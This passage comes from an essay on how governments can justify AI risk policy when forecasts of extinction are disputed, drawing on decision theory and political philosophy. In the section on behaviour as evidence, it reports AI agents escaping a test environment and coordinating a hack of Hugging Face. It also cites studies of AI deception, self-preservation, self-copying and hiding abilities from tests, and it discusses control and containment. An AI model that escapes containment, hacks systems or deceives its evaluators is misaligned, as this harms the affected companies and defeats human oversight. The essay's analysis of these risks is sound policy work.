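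In step 4 the planners would find that testing is not justified below its break-even probability of 0.05%, as before, and the halt is not justified below about 0.8%. Even the disclosure duty is not justified below 0.005%, unless it has other benefits, such as exposing fraud. When the risk of extinction is negligible, a policy needs other benefits to justify it, which is why many of Narayanan and Kapoor's measures also deal with hackers and disease.

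Planners can choose between the policies by comparing their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. A cautious planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The halt's largest regret is $49,410, in the low-risk future, where the disclosure duty would have been best. Testing and disclosure have far larger regrets in the high-risk future, $450,500 and $530,010, so the planner chooses the halt. But if a colleague removes the 10% future from the list as too far-fetched, the largest regret for testing drops to $500, and the planner chooses testing by a wide margin.

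Nobody in this example gave the 10% future a probability, but including it determined the policy. Planners can't include every future, because somebody can always imagine a worse one, so they have to judge which are plausible. The dispute over p(doom) then becomes a dispute over which futures to include. The method does make that judgement easier to see, because an opponent of the halt can point to the column that led to it and ask for evidence that such a future is possible.

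### Planning for what a government must be able to do

Capability-based planning applies the same idea to preparations for a crisis. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would have to order a shutdown. They can find out that nobody has that power without knowing how likely the event is.

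Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on four dangers: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI-assisted biological attacks. Within each, they looked for scenarios that differed in three ways chosen beforehand, such as whether anyone intended the harm. Each difference had two options, which gives eight combinations. They then described actions a government might have to take, such as containing a model or organising joint action with other countries. For each action, they judged whether it would apply, whether it would work, whether it would cause damage elsewhere and whether it had any substitute.

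Getting institutions to act quickly and coordinating with other countries ranked highest among preparations under most of the decision rules that Mengesha and colleagues considered. The ranking changed when they counted only actions that would decisively stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions then met the standard in 4% of the scenarios, while containing a deployed model did so in 32%, more than any other action. A government might therefore agree quickly on coordination but still have to decide how much to spend on the ability to shut systems down.

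Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, so their rankings are mainly an illustration. They also acknowledge that the choice of scenarios can distort a plan. When US officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios for emergencies, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism too. Choosing in advance which characteristics will vary between scenarios makes such a bias easier to spot but doesn't remove it, and when several scenarios fitted the same combination of characteristics, they took the more severe ones.

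### If-then commitments

The table suggests starting with disclosure or testing, and halting only if there are signs that the risk is high. An if-then commitment makes such a plan binding by specifying the sign and the response in advance. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, the developer will not release it until outside experts have approved the safeguards.

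People who disagree about the future can accept a conditional promise like this for opposite reasons. A pessimist expects the condition to be met soon and wants the safeguards ready. A sceptic expects that it never will be, in which case the promise requires almost nothing of anyone.

The leading AI companies have voluntarily adopted commitments of this kind, but their thresholds differ, and outsiders can't reliably tell whether a model has crossed one. Competition can also weaken these commitments. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to relax required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest a further difficulty, because players who don't know where a catastrophic threshold lies stop contributing enough to avoid it, even if they all want to avoid it.

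Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a register where companies and agencies file what they would do in a range of scenarios. Companies could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, wants a named person responsible for each consequential decision, and wants someone to have used or tested the power to stop the system. This is a sensible addition, because a threshold has no effect if nobody in the company can enforce it when a release is due.

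### Behaviour as evidence

If a rule responds to something an AI system has done, the government can justify the rule with a record of the events. A developer who thinks p(doom) is nonsense can still inspect that record, and to oppose the rule would have to argue that the events did not happen or that the rule is a poor response to them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face over several days. According to McKee, a UN-mandated panel called the agents' escape from their test environment an early warning of one route to loss of human control. This evidence alone would make it reasonable to require stronger containment during tests, whatever probability one assigns to extinction.

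Kapoor and Narayanan treat the incident mainly as a security failure. They argue that known methods for controlling AI agents would have prevented it, but that more capable agents will need better methods. They want more investment in control, which means restricting and monitoring agents whether or not their goals are right. Many people in AI safety are more pessimistic and conclude that agents will learn to hide their reasoning and that the incidents will get worse. Both groups can support stricter containment. To justify a halt, however, a government would have to argue that such incidents could lead to extinction, which again requires a forecast.

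Laboratory studies might narrow that gap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 of them for evidence of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the authors judged whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory.

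Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This rates the evidence and does not mean that the probability is low. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with several independent demonstrations, though often in artificial situations. The two studies of self-copying gave conflicting results. The evidence leaned against AIs having situational awareness, which is roughly an AI's knowledge of what it is and the situation it is in. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

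A grade of "weakly plausible" can support some policies better than others. Uuk and colleagues recommend better tests and more monitoring, and they advise against both dismissal and short-term alarm. The grade would give little support for banning a technology. It is also partly out of date, because it covers only systems available up to mid-2025. About a year later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a real company.

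### The cost of waiting for evidence

Policies that respond to observed behaviour work only if warning signs appear early enough. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly confident that they will. They point out that the agents in the recent incidents were bad at hiding what they did and still far from capable of serious harm, yet the public reaction was fierce. If AI improves gradually, small accidents should keep coming before large ones, and governments can tighten the rules as they learn.

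The AI Futures Project expects more abrupt change. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will be able to do things Narayanan and Kapoor assume are impossible. A threshold that seemed distant might then be months away. An AI that had learned to hide its abilities might also pass its tests, so its observed behaviour would be falsely reassuring.

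Even without a sudden jump, evidence can go out of date while officials are considering it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete had been doubling every five to seven months. At that rate, if a legislature takes two years to turn a finding into law, AI will be handling tasks 11 to 28 times as long by the time the law takes effect. The essay also describes a preprint that argued this growth was about to level off, and that appeared on the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend.

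Some evidence will never be available in advance. The most convincing test of whether an AI could escape and resist recapture would be to let it try, and no responsible researcher would do that with a system that might succeed. Uuk and colleagues conclude that there may be a limit to how realistically the most dangerous properties can be studied. If regulators demand the same standard of proof for every risk, they will tend to neglect those hardest to study safely. Uuk and colleagues therefore want regulators to adjust the standard to the type of risk.

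This objection is strong against a government that waits passively, but a government can also act to get evidence sooner. It can require companies to report incidents and give outside researchers access to models, and it can pay for realistic tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Sceptics have some reason to welcome these measures, since the evidence could show that the danger is exaggerated.

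The government would still have to decide how early to act. If it needs a year to put safeguards in place, it must set the threshold at an ability that AI will reach at least a year before the dangerous one. Choosing that threshold requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve, but people can check that forecast within a year or two.

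## Whether governments must justify disputed facts as well as values

A developer who thinks the forecast behind an AI rule is nonsense still has to obey the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this, relying on a principle from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls had religious and moral disputes in mind, so it is unclear whether the principle covers a prediction such as "AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction."

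### What Rawls required

People who live under free institutions will never all agree about religion, morality or how to live. A Catholic and an atheist can both reason carefully and honestly and still disagree, yet they live under the same laws. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, argues that citizens may use political power over each other only if they sincerely think their reasons are sufficient, and reasonably think that others might reasonably accept those reasons too. It isn't enough for others to understand the reasons, since Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why John Calvin wanted him dead without having any reason to accept it.

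This differs from requiring consent, because nobody needs to have agreed to anything. It also differs from requiring truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains. Even if one religion were true, its teachings would not be a proper basis for coercing people who reasonably believe in another.

Rawls calls citizens reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them when others do. They also accept that people who reason well will often disagree, for reasons Rawls calls the "burdens of judgment":

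- evidence, including scientific evidence, is often complex and conflicting;
- people can agree about what matters but give it different weight;
- concepts are vague and leave hard cases;
- a person's whole experience of life affects how they assess evidence and values;
- there are often moral considerations on both sides of a question;
- no institution can make room for every value.

Several of these apply to AI forecasts. The evidence conflicts, and "loss of control" is a vague term. Someone who has watched predictions about AI fail for 30 years will probably judge a new one differently from someone who joined an AI company in 2023.

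But Rawls limited the principle to constitutional essentials, such as basic rights, and matters of basic justice. Citizens could vote on other laws according to their wider beliefs. The principle might therefore cover a ban on publishing AI models, if publishing a model counts as free expression, but probably not a duty to report AI accidents. Quong (2004), in *The Scope of Public Reason*, doubts there are good grounds for this narrow scope and contrasts it with a broad view that applies the principle, whenever possible, to every political decision in which citizens coerce each other. On the broad view, the reporting duty needs a public justification too.

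Rawls's rule for facts is that citizens arguing about fundamental political questions should rely on widely accepted truths and on the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. They should leave out elaborate, disputed economic theories. Read literally, this rule excludes the 5% estimate, which is at least as disputed as any economic theory. But Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016), in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, object that Rawls never explains when science counts as uncontroversial or why disputed science should be left out. Human-caused global warming is uncontroversial among climate scientists but not among voters, so it matters whose disagreement counts. It matters little for AI extinction, because experts disagree among themselves and so does the public.

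### Why facts might be different

Some philosophers who accept Rawls's approach to moral disputes would not extend it to factual ones. Brighouse (1998), in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, argues that a major change in someone's moral beliefs can change their identity, while a change in their empirical beliefs does not. Lister (2007), in *Public Reason and Moral Compromise*, argues that the moral problem public reason is meant to solve arises when, for example, a law is based on one group's idea of salvation, but not when people disagree about supply and demand.

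They seem largely right about what such beliefs mean to people. A believer who has to live by another religion's rules may lose what gives their life meaning, whereas a developer whose p(doom) rises from 0.01% to 5% has changed their mind about a technology. People who treat a high p(doom) as a sign of commitment to AI safety may be exceptions.

However, identity is probably not what makes a justification necessary. A defendant convicted because of a faulty DNA test has a right to see the evidence, even though their opinion of DNA tests is probably not part of who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains that many defenders of public justification think the state has to justify coercion, because people owe each other a certain respect when they can use force. A halt to AI development would force the developer to stop working, whatever the developer's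 estimate meant to them.

Another reason to treat facts differently is that experts can settle them. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, collects several versions of this argument before rejecting it. The philosopher Brian Barry compared equal teaching time for creationism to giving astrologers half the government's astronomy budget. Catriona McKinnon argues that it is unreasonable to deny that humans are warming the climate. On this view, a government may act on what experts have found and owes no further explanation to people who won't accept it, but the argument works only where experts have reached a conclusion.

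### The duty to justify facts

Bellolio, a political theorist in Chile, thinks governments must justify the factual claims behind coercive laws as well as the moral ones. Otherwise, officials could choose whatever facts suited them, and a president who based policy on the belief that climate change is a hoax would break no rule of public justification.

Bellolio argues that people's factual beliefs and values are hard to separate. Christianity, for example, depends on the historical claim that Jesus rose from the dead. In the United States, views on climate change have become a sign of political loyalty, like views on guns and abortion. Even people who agree that the law should prevent harm may disagree about whether smoking cannabis harms anyone else. This argument is a good reply to Brighouse and Lister on climate, but it is less convincing on AI, which doesn't yet divide people so neatly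 along party lines. President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz, both Republicans, reacted quite differently to the warnings of September 2026.

Bellolio also argues that a law usually needs both a moral and a factual premise, and loses its justification if either fails. For centuries popes claimed authority over western Europe under a decree attributed to the Roman emperor Constantine. Their claim depended on the moral premise that people should respect ancient decrees and the factual premise that Constantine had issued this one. Scholars eventually showed that someone at the papal court had forged it in the eighth century. The claim then failed even for people who still believed in respecting ancient decrees.

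This is Bellolio's best argument for a case like AI. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that extinction would be terrible. Much of the dispute is therefore what the philosopher Klemens Kappel calls fact-dependent, meaning that it would disappear if people agreed on the facts. If a government had to justify only its values, it could choose any probability of extinction it liked and defend a halt on the grounds that extinction is bad.

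The remaining argument is that most people, whatever they believe about climate change, trust others who seem knowledgeable and well-meaning instead of checking the data themselves. The philosopher Neil Levy concludes that conservatives who reject climate science don't reason worse than liberals who accept it, and Bellolio calls these conservatives "epistemically unlucky" rather than unreasonable. Even someone who believes the Earth is flat can treat fellow citizens fairly, which is most of what Rawls meant by being reasonable. Bellolio therefore thinks governments owe such people a justification too. This may be too generous to people who ignore overwhelming evidence, but even if it is, a government could still owe an explanation to someone who doubts a p(doom).

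### When the experts disagree

A citizen who wants to rely on experts about climate change can easily find out what most of them think. This doesn't work for the risk of AI extinction, because experts as eminent as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about it. To choose between them, a citizen would have to assess their arguments, which relying on experts was supposed to make unnecessary.

Officials have the same problem. If they say that experts put the risk at 5%, they have chosen some experts over others, and the developer can ask why. So even if McKinnon's argument is right about climate change, it doesn't excuse a government from explaining its beliefs about AI.

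Philosophers disagree about how confident people should remain when equally capable people disagree with them. If two friends who are good at arithmetic get different totals for a restaurant bill, each should become less sure, but many philosophers think that people can keep their confidence in a moral or religious dispute. AI forecasting resembles both cases, because there is a right answer, as with the bill, but nobody can check it, as in a moral or religious dispute. Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, argues that followers of Rawls don't need to settle this, because what a person should believe is a different question from how a society should manage disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton may be entitled to believe that the risk is 10–20% even if a government isn't entitled to restrict people on that basis.

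Scientific advice also involves values, as Douglas's example of the rat livers showed. Badano argues in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries of the Political Forum* that scientists who advise policymakers therefore have a duty to follow public reason. An AI forecaster who advised a ministry would then have to defend any value judgement in the estimate with reasons that other citizens could accept. For instance, a forecaster who thought a missed danger much worse than a false alarm could not raise the estimate for that reason without saying so.

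Even if everyone accepted the 5% estimate, they might disagree about what to do. Pettigrew (2024), in *Three questions for liberals*, points out that some people give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes and others to the best, and that there is no neutral way to decide which attitudes to risk are reasonable. One person might want to halt AI development, while another might prefer to take the chance for the sake of new medicines. So a government would have to justify its attitude to risk as well as its facts.

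### What a strict rule would forbid

If governments may never act on factual claims that reasonable people reject, they must stop doing much of what they do now. Kogelmann and Stich (2021), in *Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy Volume 7*, make this argument about regulatory agencies, which write many of the government's detailed rules. The reasons for those rules include extremely complex findings from the natural and social sciences. Most citizens don't understand many of these findings, and experts dispute some of them, so most citizens can't be said to accept the reasons. Kogelmann and Stich conclude that public reason is incompatible with the modern administrative state. They add that egalitarian policies need such a state, so philosophers who support both public reason and greater equality must choose between them.

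Citizens' lack of understanding may be a smaller problem than disagreement among experts, which affects some of the most important things governments do. Donahue (2023), in *The Dark Knowledge Problem*, argues that a public justification need not be an argument from premises that listeners would accept. People have good reason to trust a bridge whose design they couldn't follow, at least if engineers agree about it and similar bridges have stayed up.

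A central bank may raise interest rates because it expects inflation to rise over the next two years. Other economists may dispute the forecast, and some people may lose their jobs because of the decision. A strict defender of public reason could reply that an interest rate doesn't order anyone to do anything. The pandemic rules of 2020 did give orders, since governments closed schools and confined people to their homes. Bellolio cites Winsberg and colleagues, who argue that most governments lacked strong evidence for such sweeping restrictions. They may be right, but a strict rule would also have forbidden much milder measures if any reasonable person doubted the forecasts behind them.

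Climate policy has the same difficulty even though scientists agree about the cause of global warming. The right level for a carbon tax depends on how much damage the warming will do over many decades and how well people will adapt, and economists disagree about both.

Kogelmann and Stich treat the conflict as a problem for public reason and for equality. But most people think that at least some of these agencies and policies are legitimate, so it seems more likely that the strict rule is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need a rule that strict, because they ask for better explanations as a policy becomes more burdensome. That would allow a central bank to act on a disputed forecast while still ruling out a halt based on p(doom). An inflation forecast also differs from p(doom) in practice, because people can compare it with what happened two years later, and the bank can lower interest rates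 again if the forecast was wrong.

The strict rule is also one-sided. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, explain that the usual principle forbids governments to enforce unjustified laws but doesn't require them to enforce justified ones. A government that leaves AI companies alone would then owe nothing to a citizen who thinks those companies have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Yet Pettigrew notes that a state that permits a practice also uses force against anyone who tries to stop it. Police would, for example, remove a protester who blocked a data centre's entrance. Defenders of the rule can answer that laws against obstruction protect everyone, whatever they think of AI. That answers the protester's complaint about the police, but not the complaint that the government has left everyone exposed to the danger.

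Barrett and Schmidt would treat public justification as an important principle that a government can override when the moral stakes are high. They reach this view by asking how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose you are 60% confident in a theory that favours killing someone for a slightly better result, and 40% in one that condemns it as a grave wrong. You should refuse, because killing would risk a grave wrong for a small gain.

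An official who overrode public justification because the stakes of extinction are so high would still have to say how likely extinction is, which is what the developer disputes. The exception would therefore let officials rely on the estimate that the principle had excluded. Barrett and Schmidt also point out that a government may do better to follow a rule even when breaking it would occasionally be right. They compare this to a complete ban on torture, which makes sense if officials would often misjudge when torture was necessary. Similarly, a government that could ignore public justification whenever it saw a grave threat might become too quick to judge threats as grave.

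### Justifying a law to people who still disagree

A government can owe someone a justification without needing their agreement. Rawls held that a law can bind citizens who don't think it the most reasonable one, if officials and citizens followed public reason in making it. Bellolio wants governments to give reasons to people who deny climate change, but not to adjust policies to suit them. The developer could demand the evidence for a halt and a reply to their objections, but could not veto the halt by remaining unconvinced.

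How much this helps a government depends on how the test is worded. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people *can reject*. Rawls asked whether other citizens might reasonably *accept* the reasons. A 5% estimate could meet Rawls's condition but not theirs, since reasonable developers might disagree about whether the arguments for it are persuasive. But Rawls also warned against relying on controversial science, so meeting this condition doesn't show that he would have allowed the estimate.

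Badano and Bonotti defend a test between these extremes in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*. A reason counts as public if citizens can assess it by shared standards, even if some then reject it. Badano and Bonotti argue that this test admits scientific reasons that a stricter one would exclude. A bare p(doom) would do badly on it because citizens would have nothing to assess. An estimate published with its reasoning and evidence would do better, even if it changed few sceptics' minds.

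Kogelmann and Stich suggest that when reasonable people disagree about science, public reason requires officials to rely only on premises everyone shares. For AI, these premises would include the record of the Hugging Face hack, which supports stricter containment but not a halt.

Some philosophers hold that a law is justified if every reasonable person has a sufficient reason of their own to accept it, even if those reasons rest on different premises. Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team could both support disclosure, for example, without accepting each other's forecasts. This approach makes disclosure easier to justify but a halt harder, because people can also use their private reasons to reject a law. A reasonable developer who puts the risk at 0.01% has a strong reason to reject a halt.

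### Legitimacy without public justification

Other philosophers, including David Enoch in *Against Public Reason* (2015), think the whole approach is a mistake. Joseph Raz argued that there may be no stable position between requiring people's actual agreement and requiring only good reasons. Depending on which developers count as reasonable, a government either could never justify halting all developers or would only have to be right about the evidence. Critics add that many reasonable people reject the principle of public justification itself. Its defenders can reply that the principle doesn't have to pass its own test because it doesn't coerce anyone.

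Someone who rejects public justification could judge a policy by its results. A utilitarian, who wants whatever does the most good overall, would still care about disagreement, because people who resent a law may evade it or vote to repeal it. But whether a halt was justified would depend on what it achieved, not on whether anyone had explained it. The official would therefore still have to rely on the probability, and people who doubt it would have no separate protection.

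Respect for those people might not require neutrality. Jonathan Turner, writing in the same Oxford volume as Kogelmann and Stich, argues that a state can reject a citizen's view as false and still respect the citizen. People want their beliefs to be true, so telling them they are wrong can be more respectful than staying neutral. On Turner's view, the state could tell the developer that 0.01% is too low, but it would have to treat the developer as someone who also wants to find the right answer and might have it.

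In another chapter, James Lindley Wilson bases democratic authority on people's claim to control their own lives. Laws affect the choices open to everyone, so each citizen has an equal claim to decide what the laws should be. If Congress passed a halt after a fair vote, the developer would have a reason to obey it even if they rejected every forecast its supporters had quoted. The order of June 2026 that cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models is harder to defend in this way, because the people it targeted had no share in American lawmaking.

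## Whether a policy can be legitimate when citizens cannot agree on the facts

If Congress voted for a halt, the losing side could object that the majority was wrong about the risk. Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, considers disputes in which both sides want the same things and disagree only about a fact, and asks whether anything could give the losers a reason to accept the decision anyway. Kappel examines eight possible answers and finds fault with all of them.

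### Affirmers and Deniers

Kappel imagines a country that has to choose one policy for everyone. One large group, the Affirmers, firmly believes some factual claim, and another, the Deniers, firmly believes it is false. If they agreed about the claim, they would agree about the policy. They have argued for years and shared their evidence, and each group has an explanation of how the other can seem rational and still be badly mistaken. One of Kappel's real examples is genetically modified food. In a 2010 survey, 59% of people in the European Union disagreed that it was safe for their health, although no regulator or scientific study had documented a danger.

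For AI, the two groups could disagree about whether the extinction risk is high enough to warrant a halt. "High enough" is partly a matter of values, so their dispute is purely factual only if they agree on the threshold. Suppose both accept the earlier example, in which a halt costs each person $50,000, removes 60% of the risk and is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.8%. The Affirmers put the risk at 3%, like the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, and the Deniers put it at 0.38%, like the median superforecaster. Both groups care equally about human survival, but only the Affirmers want a halt.

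In Kappel's terms, a policy is correct if both groups would rank it highest once they believed the truth. This definition is awkward for risks, because if the truth in question is whether AI will kill everyone, a halt in response to a real 3% risk would be incorrect 97% of the time. It makes more sense to ask which group's estimate the evidence supports, though evidence this thin may not clearly support either.

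### What legitimacy has to do

Kappel thinks the point of legitimacy is to reconcile people to policies they disagree with, and that it can do this only if it meets five requirements.

1. Distinctness: being legitimate is not the same as being right.
2. Determinateness: if the political system works and officials have framed the choice properly, at least one option turns out to be legitimate.
3. Accessibility: both sides can work out which option that is, and agree on it.
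4. Non-arbitrariness: if there is a correct answer, whatever makes a decision legitimate also makes it more likely to be correct. People have little reason to respect a method that does no better than chance.
5. Reason-giving: people have a moral reason to comply with a legitimate decision, though other reasons may outweigh it.

The table shows how each of Kappel's eight candidates would settle the question of a halt, and which requirements defeat it.

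| Source of legitimacy | A halt is legitimate if | What it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | both groups would choose it if they knew the truth about the risk | distinctness, accessibility |
| Full rationality | both would choose it if they responded perfectly to the evidence | accessibility or determinateness |
| Reasonable belief | both would choose it if they held careful, informed beliefs | determinateness, or accessibility if the standard is strict |
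| Convergence | it is the highest option on which their rankings meet | determinateness |
| Common ground | it is the best choice given only the beliefs they share | non-arbitrariness, reason-giving |
| Majority vote | it is the best choice given the view of the risk that wins a vote | non-arbitrariness, accessibility |
| Experts | it is the best choice given the experts' view of the risk | accessibility |
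| Elected policymakers | they choose it, using whatever view of the risk they like | non-arbitrariness |

Truth fails as a test of legitimacy because the only answer to a Denier who asked why the halt was legitimate would be that the risk is above 0.8%, which the Denier disputes. Full rationality is little better as a test. If the evidence supports just one rational estimate, each group will think its own estimate is the rational one. If several estimates can be fully rational, both groups may hold one, and then the test doesn't select a policy.

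A lower standard is easier to agree on. Affirmers can grant that Deniers have thought carefully, considered the evidence and made no obvious mistakes. But then the estimates of 3% and 0.38% both pass, and the test again gives no way to choose between them. If someone tightens the standard until only one estimate passes, the groups will disagree about which one passes.

Kappel illustrates convergence with a couple choosing a holiday. One prefers Denmark, then Italy, then Poland, and the other has the reverse order, so they go to Italy. This doesn't work if there are only two options and each side prefers a different one.

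AI policy has more than two options, so convergence works better here than Kappel suggests. On the earlier figures, Affirmers think a halt would be worth $130,000 to each person and mandatory testing $29,500. Deniers think testing would be worth $3,300 and a halt would cost each person $27,200. Testing is therefore the Deniers' first choice and the Affirmers' second, but the Affirmers would give up about $100,000 each, by their own estimate, in accepting it. The compromise also depends on who draws up the list of options, since adding a two-year pause might change it.

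Common ground means setting aside every disputed belief and choosing on the basis of what remains, which is roughly Rawls's rule for controversial science. Robust policies are one version of it. Kappel objects that this leaves out the fact on which the right choice depends, so the groups would choose correctly only by luck. Affirmers who expect a catastrophe would have little reason to accept a policy that ignores it. This is a good objection to basing a whole policy on common ground, but not to starting with a disclosure duty while the argument continues.

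### Does doing nothing need a justification?

On Kappel's account, a government that leaves AI companies alone has to pass the same tests as one that orders a halt, even if it doesn't seem to be forcing anyone to do anything. Many real disputes have no non-coercive option. Looser rules on modified crops, for example, would still be rules that the state enforces. Even if a climate policy restricted nobody, the government would have to explain why it was the right choice given what people know about the climate.

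Kappel's point about coercion only partly applies to AI. The state uses some force even when it leaves AI companies alone, for instance against protesters who block data centres, but a halt would require far more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a halt led by the United States and China. It would ban some research on AI algorithms and the training of any model with more than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites, and intelligence agencies would help find hidden chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule,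 though they think the present course creates more.

Compared with a halt, leaving AI companies alone is close to non-coercive, so a developer could fairly demand a fuller justification for the halt. But a citizen who puts the risk at 3% can also ask why the government is willing to run it. If no policy can pass Kappel's tests, doing nothing can't pass them either. So even if restrictions lack legitimacy, as Narayanan and Kapoor conclude by a different argument, that would favour inaction only if coercing people needs more justification than exposing them to danger. Kappel treats whether it does as a separate question.

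### Letting a procedure decide

Democracies usually settle disputes by voting. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a majority can be very reliable if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each voter is right only 49% of the time.

A vote on whether the risk exceeds 0.8% could therefore be very reliable or very unreliable, and nobody knows which. Voters also get much of their information from the same sources, so they don't judge independently. Kappel adds that the losers will always have grounds for doubting the result. If Deniers think that propaganda has misled the Affirmers, they will think the same of a majority that votes for a halt.

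Leaving the question to experts only shifts the dispute to which experts to trust, because choosing between AI experts and superforecasters would in effect mean choosing the policy. Kappel accepts that delegation works well when both sides recognise the same experts.

Elected officials could also choose whichever view of the facts they preferred, which Kappel thinks is close to what happens in many democracies. Voters might punish officials who ignored the evidence, but the policy would still be legitimate. Kappel thinks this makes most sense if the correct policy is whatever a fair process produces. That is very hard to believe about policy on extinction risk, because a vote can't change whether people can control a superintelligence.

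Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, defends democratic procedures while maintaining that political questions can have correct answers. Estlund argues that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A fair procedure isn't enough either, because a government could then decide whether to halt AI development by tossing a coin. Estlund concludes that democracy's authority comes partly from its tendency to do better than chance. Democracy doesn't have to be the most accurate method there is, only the most accurate of those that people with any acceptable point of view could agree to.

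Estlund compares this to a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner is innocent should not unlock the cell, and a neighbour who thinks an acquitted man is guilty should not punish him. The verdict binds them even if it is wrong, but it wouldn't if juries decided at random. Nobody asked the jailer to consent to the system, but Estlund argues that the jailer would be wrong to refuse if asked, and that this can give a system authority just as actual consent would.

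This partly answers Kappel. A Denier who loses a vote on a halt doesn't have to believe that voters understand AI, only that democratic government does better than chance across all the questions it decides. Many more people could agree on that. But a procedure with a good general record can still be bad at one kind of question. Jurors hear evidence about past crimes, and later discoveries sometimes show which verdicts were wrong, whereas no legislature has had such feedback about extinction. Estlund also accepts that a law can be too unjust to bind people, and an Affirmer might say that exposing everyone to a 3% chance of death is that unjust.

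A government could give the decision to an agency that answers to elected politicians and holds hearings in which each side questions the other's experts. This would copy some features that make juries reliable. Ideally, both sides would agree on how to appoint the agency's experts before anyone knew what those experts would say. That is hard to do now for AI, because people already know which groups tend to give high estimates.

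The philosopher Fabienne Peter thinks that legitimacy takes more than a good procedure. In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Peter (2020) rejects accounts that base legitimacy only on citizens' will, only on their beliefs or only on the facts, and defends a mixture. In a later book, Peter argues that legitimacy also depends on how decision-makers respond to evidence, using climate change as an example. On this view, a halt would not be legitimate if Congress had ignored the evidence, even if the vote was fair. Accessibility is again a problem, because Affirmers and Deniers both think they have responded to the evidence properly.

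Kappel sees several ways for governments to proceed. Different sources of legitimacy might work in different cases, or a government could use whichever comes closest to meeting all five requirements. Kappel also suggests treating legitimacy as one merit of a policy among several, so that when no source can provide it, officials decide on other grounds, such as expected benefits or rights. But the expected benefits of a halt depend on whether officials use 3% or 0.38%. An imperfect vote seems better, because the losers can at least try to win the next one.

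### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly might judge the risk better than the whole electorate. Organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, and the members hear from experts and discuss the question before they decide. *Democratic Alarmism* describes an assembly on urban planning in Vancouver. The city council hired an independent firm to run it and later called the members back to approve the final plans. More than 91% of the members were satisfied with how the council had used their recommendations, compared with 56% of the wider community.

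The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that nobody elected the members of such assemblies, so they have no authority to speak for everyone else. But studies suggest that the public often accepts the members as representative. For AI, choosing the experts who brief the members is a harder problem. Each side could choose half, but the assembly might still end up as divided as the participants in the 2022 tournament. It would probably be more useful for deciding how much risk to accept in return for better medicine, a question on which forecasters have no special authority.

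### A prohibition until scientists agree

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists people who rarely sign the same statement, such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

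These conditions apply only to lifting the prohibition, so Affirmers and Deniers may not both be able to accept them in advance, even though the conditions depend on both scientists and the public. Imposing the prohibition would not require a consensus that superintelligence is dangerous, and no such consensus exists. If scientists never agree, the outcome again depends on which side bears the burden of proof. The prohibition would never end under these conditions, whereas companies could carry on indefinitely under a rule that let governments restrict AI only once scientists agreed it was dangerous.

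Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description would fit a licensing rule, which a company can satisfy by making its system safe enough. Under the statement, a company with a safe system would still have to wait for scientists to agree that it was safe and for the public to support it.

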